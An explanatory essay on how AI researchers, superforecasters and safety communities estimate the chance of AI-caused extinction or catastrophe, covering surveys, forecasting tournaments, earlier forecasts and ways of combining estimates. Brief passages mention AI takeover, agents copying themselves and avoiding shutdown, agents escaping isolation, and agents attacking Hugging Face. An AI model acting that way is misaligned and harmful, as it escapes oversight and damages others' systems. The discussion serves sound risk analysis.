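| The chance that machines better than people at every task, once they exist, have "extremely bad" effects such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
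| The chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The chance that human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The chance that AI causes it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers.

The median for the third question was twice the median for extinction by AI in general. This is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be the more likely of the two. The difference is smaller than it looks, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Just under half of one group said 10% or more, compared with just over half of the other, which was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

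Answers about timing were even less consistent. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but it did not give an even chance of their doing so in every occupation until 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues accept that such differences make any single figure unreliable. The 5% figure is better evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously than of how large the danger is.

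Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. More than half of all respondents thought that other people's worries about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

Many researchers also doubted part of the argument for AI takeover. The survey listed eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have by 2043, and "take actions to attain power" was the only one whose median rating fell below an even chance. A researcher who put the chance of extinction at 5% may therefore have been thinking of a cause other than AI takeover, such as a terrorist using an AI-designed virus.

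### Whether the survey exaggerates the worry

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections to the survey from several researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He said many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and that some required respondents to assume machines would one day outperform humans at everything. The first question in the table includes that assumption, but the other three do not, and respondents gave higher answers to them.

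Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that its question about extinction didn't specify how extinction would happen. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had carried out a careful risk analysis, and the survey didn't require them to defend their numbers. These are good reasons not to treat the 5% as the result of an analysis, but they don't show that respondents actually thought the danger was negligible.

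Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had left the main AI ethics conferences out of its survey. She also suspected that junior people were more likely to respond. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes, but they had no data on the missing conferences.

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, so the result could be skewed if worried researchers were more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace responds that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and offered $50 for taking part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction.

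The survey's best evidence that concern extends beyond AI safety enthusiasts comes from respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the risk was still 5%.

In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano considered how large the response bias could be if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others. In that case, if 40% of respondents gave extinction at least a 10% chance, the true share among all the researchers would still be about 18%.

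People also handle small probabilities badly. In an earlier experiment, college graduates gave estimates of AI risk almost a million times lower after researchers showed them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Some people who write 1% may only mean that they can't rule something out. Grace replies that someone who believed the chance was one in a million would be more likely to write 0% or 1% than 5%. AI researchers also work with numbers more than most people do, though nobody has repeated the experiment on them.

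AI Impacts concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, because three of its questions combine extinction with severe and permanent disempowerment. Headlines that reported a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore claimed more than the researchers had said.

A larger survey seems to contradict these findings. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and found that they were not very concerned about an existential threat. Grace criticises that survey for its 4% response rate, though she ran a competing survey. The two results may be compatible. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and someone can worry mainly about deepfakes while still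 putting the chance of extinction at 5%.

Researchers may have become more cautious since 2023. In that year, 35% said slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so some of the difference may not reflect a change in opinion.

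### Experts against superforecasters

Machine-learning researchers know about AI but may have little practice at forecasting. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions in forecasting tournaments, exchanged arguments and tried to persuade one another.

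The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, as Grace and colleagues report it.

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

The AI experts' median estimate was eight times the superforecasters', but knowledge of AI doesn't explain much of the gap, because experts on nuclear weapons and disease gave nearly as high an estimate as the AI experts did. All three expert groups studied large dangers for a living, and people who choose such work may already be more worried. Superforecasters may also be biased, because they built their records on questions that resolve within months or a few years. Expecting little to change is usually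 a good strategy for such questions, but that habit could mislead them about a technology without precedent.

Discussion did not bring the groups together. One reason is that they could not settle their main disagreements by looking up facts. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants agreed more about what AI would do in the near future than about its long-term risk. Two people could expect the same systems by 2030 and still disagree about whether those systems' successors would kill everyone. Also, nobody can score a forecast for 2100 for decades, so there was no result that could show either side it was wrong.

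The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller, more intensive exercise, which it describes in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. It chose 22 people because they disagreed about the risk from AI. The worried group, all of them experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other's estimate.

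The participants worked together to find events before 2030 that should change somebody's mind. One of the best they found was independent testers discovering that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But they expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about 5% of the gap between them.

The sceptics and the worried group were much closer when they considered the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity in that time, with severe harm including extinction, large falls in population and very low well-being. Many of the sceptics therefore did not find the danger absurd, but they expected the world to change more slowly, which would leave people more time to respond.

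### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions every few weeks or months. The ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered catastrophes caused by AI. Forecasters answered once assuming that AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and once assuming that it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

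Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimates.

| Catastrophe caused by AI by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Forecasters on both sides attributed the difference to fast progress, which leaves less time for laws and institutions to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before one that large could happen.

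To turn these figures into one estimate, a person also has to judge how likely rapid progress is. Someone who agreed with the medians and thought rapid progress had a 50% chance would put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 6%.

The 10% estimate includes catastrophes that fall short of extinction. LEAP counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. That is more than 800 million people, a far larger share of humanity than the Second World War killed, but over seven billion could survive and might eventually rebuild. The definition also includes misuse, such as an attack with an AI-designed virus.

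The definition is also too narrow, because it excludes an AI takeover that killed few people, which would still be an existential catastrophe. So the 10% can't be treated as an upper limit on existential risk either.

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament thought AI was much less likely to cause extinction than catastrophe. Karger, one of the researchers who ran it, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that they asked about the two separately. The AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. Superforecasters gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Both groups thought that most AI catastrophes would leave survivors.

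LEAP's members also expected AI to cause smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters, who were less worried than the experts on some other questions, gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. All of these forecasts came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

People who work on AI safety give much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a summit on existential security, most of them prominent in AI safety or related work, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. They know the arguments well, but somebody who thought the risk was 0.1% would have had little reason to attend, so the results reflect the views of that community rather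 than those of a typical expert.

Self-selection can raise the estimate further. Kestin and Soares surveyed a Harvard audience, whose median estimate before the talk was 50%. They attribute the difference from the researchers' 5% partly to people having chosen to attend, and partly to the question's wording and AI progress since 2023.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet check a forecast of extinction, but the target dates of many forecasts of AI progress have passed, and AI advanced faster than most of the well-known ones predicted.

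Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem such as Navier–Stokes or the Riemann hypothesis. The panel answered in August and September 2025, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes a year later, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026.

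The experts' forecast of 60% by 2040 was not strictly wrong, because it allowed for success in 2026. But if they had assumed the same chance of success each year until somebody managed it, they would have given the first year only about a 6% chance. The researchers in the 2023 survey did worse, expecting AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem.

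Superforecasters made the same kind of mistake. In the 2022 tournament, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by summer 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems achieved that score in July 2025. When the institute checked the tournament's short-range forecasts that year, it found the two groups about equally accurate across all the questions that had come due, on AI and other subjects. Forecasters who did well on these questions were no more likely than others to hold a particular view of extinction risk.

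The superforecasters have since changed their expectations. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, they expected that by 2028 AI would manage 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The experts' median forecast was 2030, and the public's was 2037.

People who were wrong about the pace of AI were not necessarily wrong to doubt the danger. An estimate of the danger has at least two parts, the chance that very capable AI arrives and the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. If a sceptic in 2022 put the first at 20% and the second at 2%, the overall estimate was 0.4%. If capable AI now looks certain, the sceptic should raise the overall estimate fivefold, to 2%. It should go higher only if the sceptic also raises the second number, and an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis would give no reason to do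 that.

By their own reasoning, forecasters who underestimated progress should therefore worry more than they did. LEAP's experts judged a catastrophe five times as likely if progress is rapid. How much more forecasters should worry depends on evidence about control, such as how agents behave when a task is impossible and how quickly developers notice that behavior.

That evidence should lower the risk estimates of people who had expected systems this capable to be out of control by now, and raise those of people who had expected developers to keep their test agents isolated.

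### Combining 0.01% and 15%

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun's estimate of the danger as below 0.01% and Geoffrey Hinton's as 10–20%. A reader who trusts both men equally and can't decide between them might average their estimates. Using 0.01% for LeCun and 15% for Hinton, the average is about 7.5%.

The plain average is about 7.5%. Another common method averages the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 15% becomes 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. The reader multiplies the two experts' odds and takes the square root, which gives their geometric mean:

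$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0001}{0.9999}\times\frac{0.15}{0.85}}\approx 0.0042$$

Converted back into a probability, this is about 0.4%. The same two opinions have produced answers that differ almost eighteenfold.

The right method depends on why the reader thinks the experts disagree. If the reader thinks one expert is right but can't tell which, the plain average is correct, because the figure is equally likely to be 15% or almost zero. The geometric mean makes more sense if the reader thinks both are partly right, but one put the odds too low and the other too high.

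Both methods have a weakness. The plain average barely reflects how confident the sceptic is. If LeCun had said 1%, a hundred times his 0.01%, the average would have risen only from 7.5% to 8%. The geometric mean is very sensitive to extreme opinions. If a single expert said the chance was exactly zero, the result would be zero, even if a thousand others gave high estimates.

Most of the gap between the two answers comes from the 0.01% estimate, so it matters whether anyone can justify a number that low. If a forecaster's 0.01% estimates are reliable, about one in 10,000 of those events will happen. Nobody has a track record that long on questions like this one. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to an event that happened within three years. One surprise doesn't prove that they were badly calibrated, but it is a reason to be wary of much smaller numbers. If no expert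 can justify going below 1% and the 0.01% is raised to that level, the plain average becomes 8% and the geometric mean about 4%, so the choice of method matters much less.

Hinton's 15% also rests on judgement and deserves the same scrutiny. If a reader lowered it to 5% and kept LeCun's estimate at 1%, the plain average would be about 3% and the geometric mean about 2%.

### Whether a small chance is enough

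Most of these estimates give a small chance of existential catastrophe. The usual case for acting anyway is that the loss would be enormous. A 1% chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive equals about 80 million deaths on average. A safety measure that cut that risk by a tenth would save about eight million lives on average, more than almost any other policy could.

People already act on smaller risks. NASA searches for asteroids although the chance that one more than a kilometre wide will hit the Earth this century is far below 1%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that many rules for managing risk treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and would normally require action. The LEAP experts' figure for 2030 was well below that level, even with rapid AI progress.

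This reasoning seems to justify too much, a worry philosophers illustrate with a story called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks his victim for a wallet containing $100 and promises to return tomorrow with a fortune. The victim thinks there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that the stranger will keep his promise. The stranger then raises the offer to $200 billion. At those odds, handing over the wallet is worth $200 on average. If the victim's doubts don't grow as fast as the promises, the stranger can always name a sum large enough to make the trade worthwhile on average.

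A 1% risk is about ten million times larger than one in a billion, and people buy insurance against less likely losses. The argument also doesn't depend on the quadrillions of future people that Dejan Grba objects to, because the lives of people already alive are enough. The stranger gives no reason to believe the promise, whereas people who warn about AI can point to an argument and some observed behaviour.

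The comparison fits better when the probability is a guess that nobody has tried to justify. If a survey respondent writes 1% only because 0% feels too confident, multiplying it by eight billion lives gives a large number that very little evidence supports. Ignoring every risk below some threshold doesn't solve this, though. A government that ignored all risks below 1% would ignore 200 independent risks of 0.5% each, even though there would be about a 63% chance of at least one happening.

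A better safeguard is to ask how much a particular action would change the risk. Suppose the risk is 1%, and a national ban on advanced AI has a 60% chance of lowering it to 0.9% and a 40% chance of raising it to 1.1%, by leaving the work to less careful developers abroad. On average the ban lowers the risk by only 0.02 percentage points, a fifth of what its supporters might hope for. If the two chances were reversed, the ban would raise the risk on average, however terrible extinction would be.

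Whether a precaution is justified also depends on its downsides, including any diseases that a delayed AI would have helped to cure. Giving outside investigators full access after an incident has few downsides and seems unlikely to make a catastrophe more likely, so a 1% risk is ample reason to require it. A worldwide halt to advanced AI would have far greater downsides, and someone who puts the danger at 1% could reasonably oppose a halt that someone who puts it at 15% would support.
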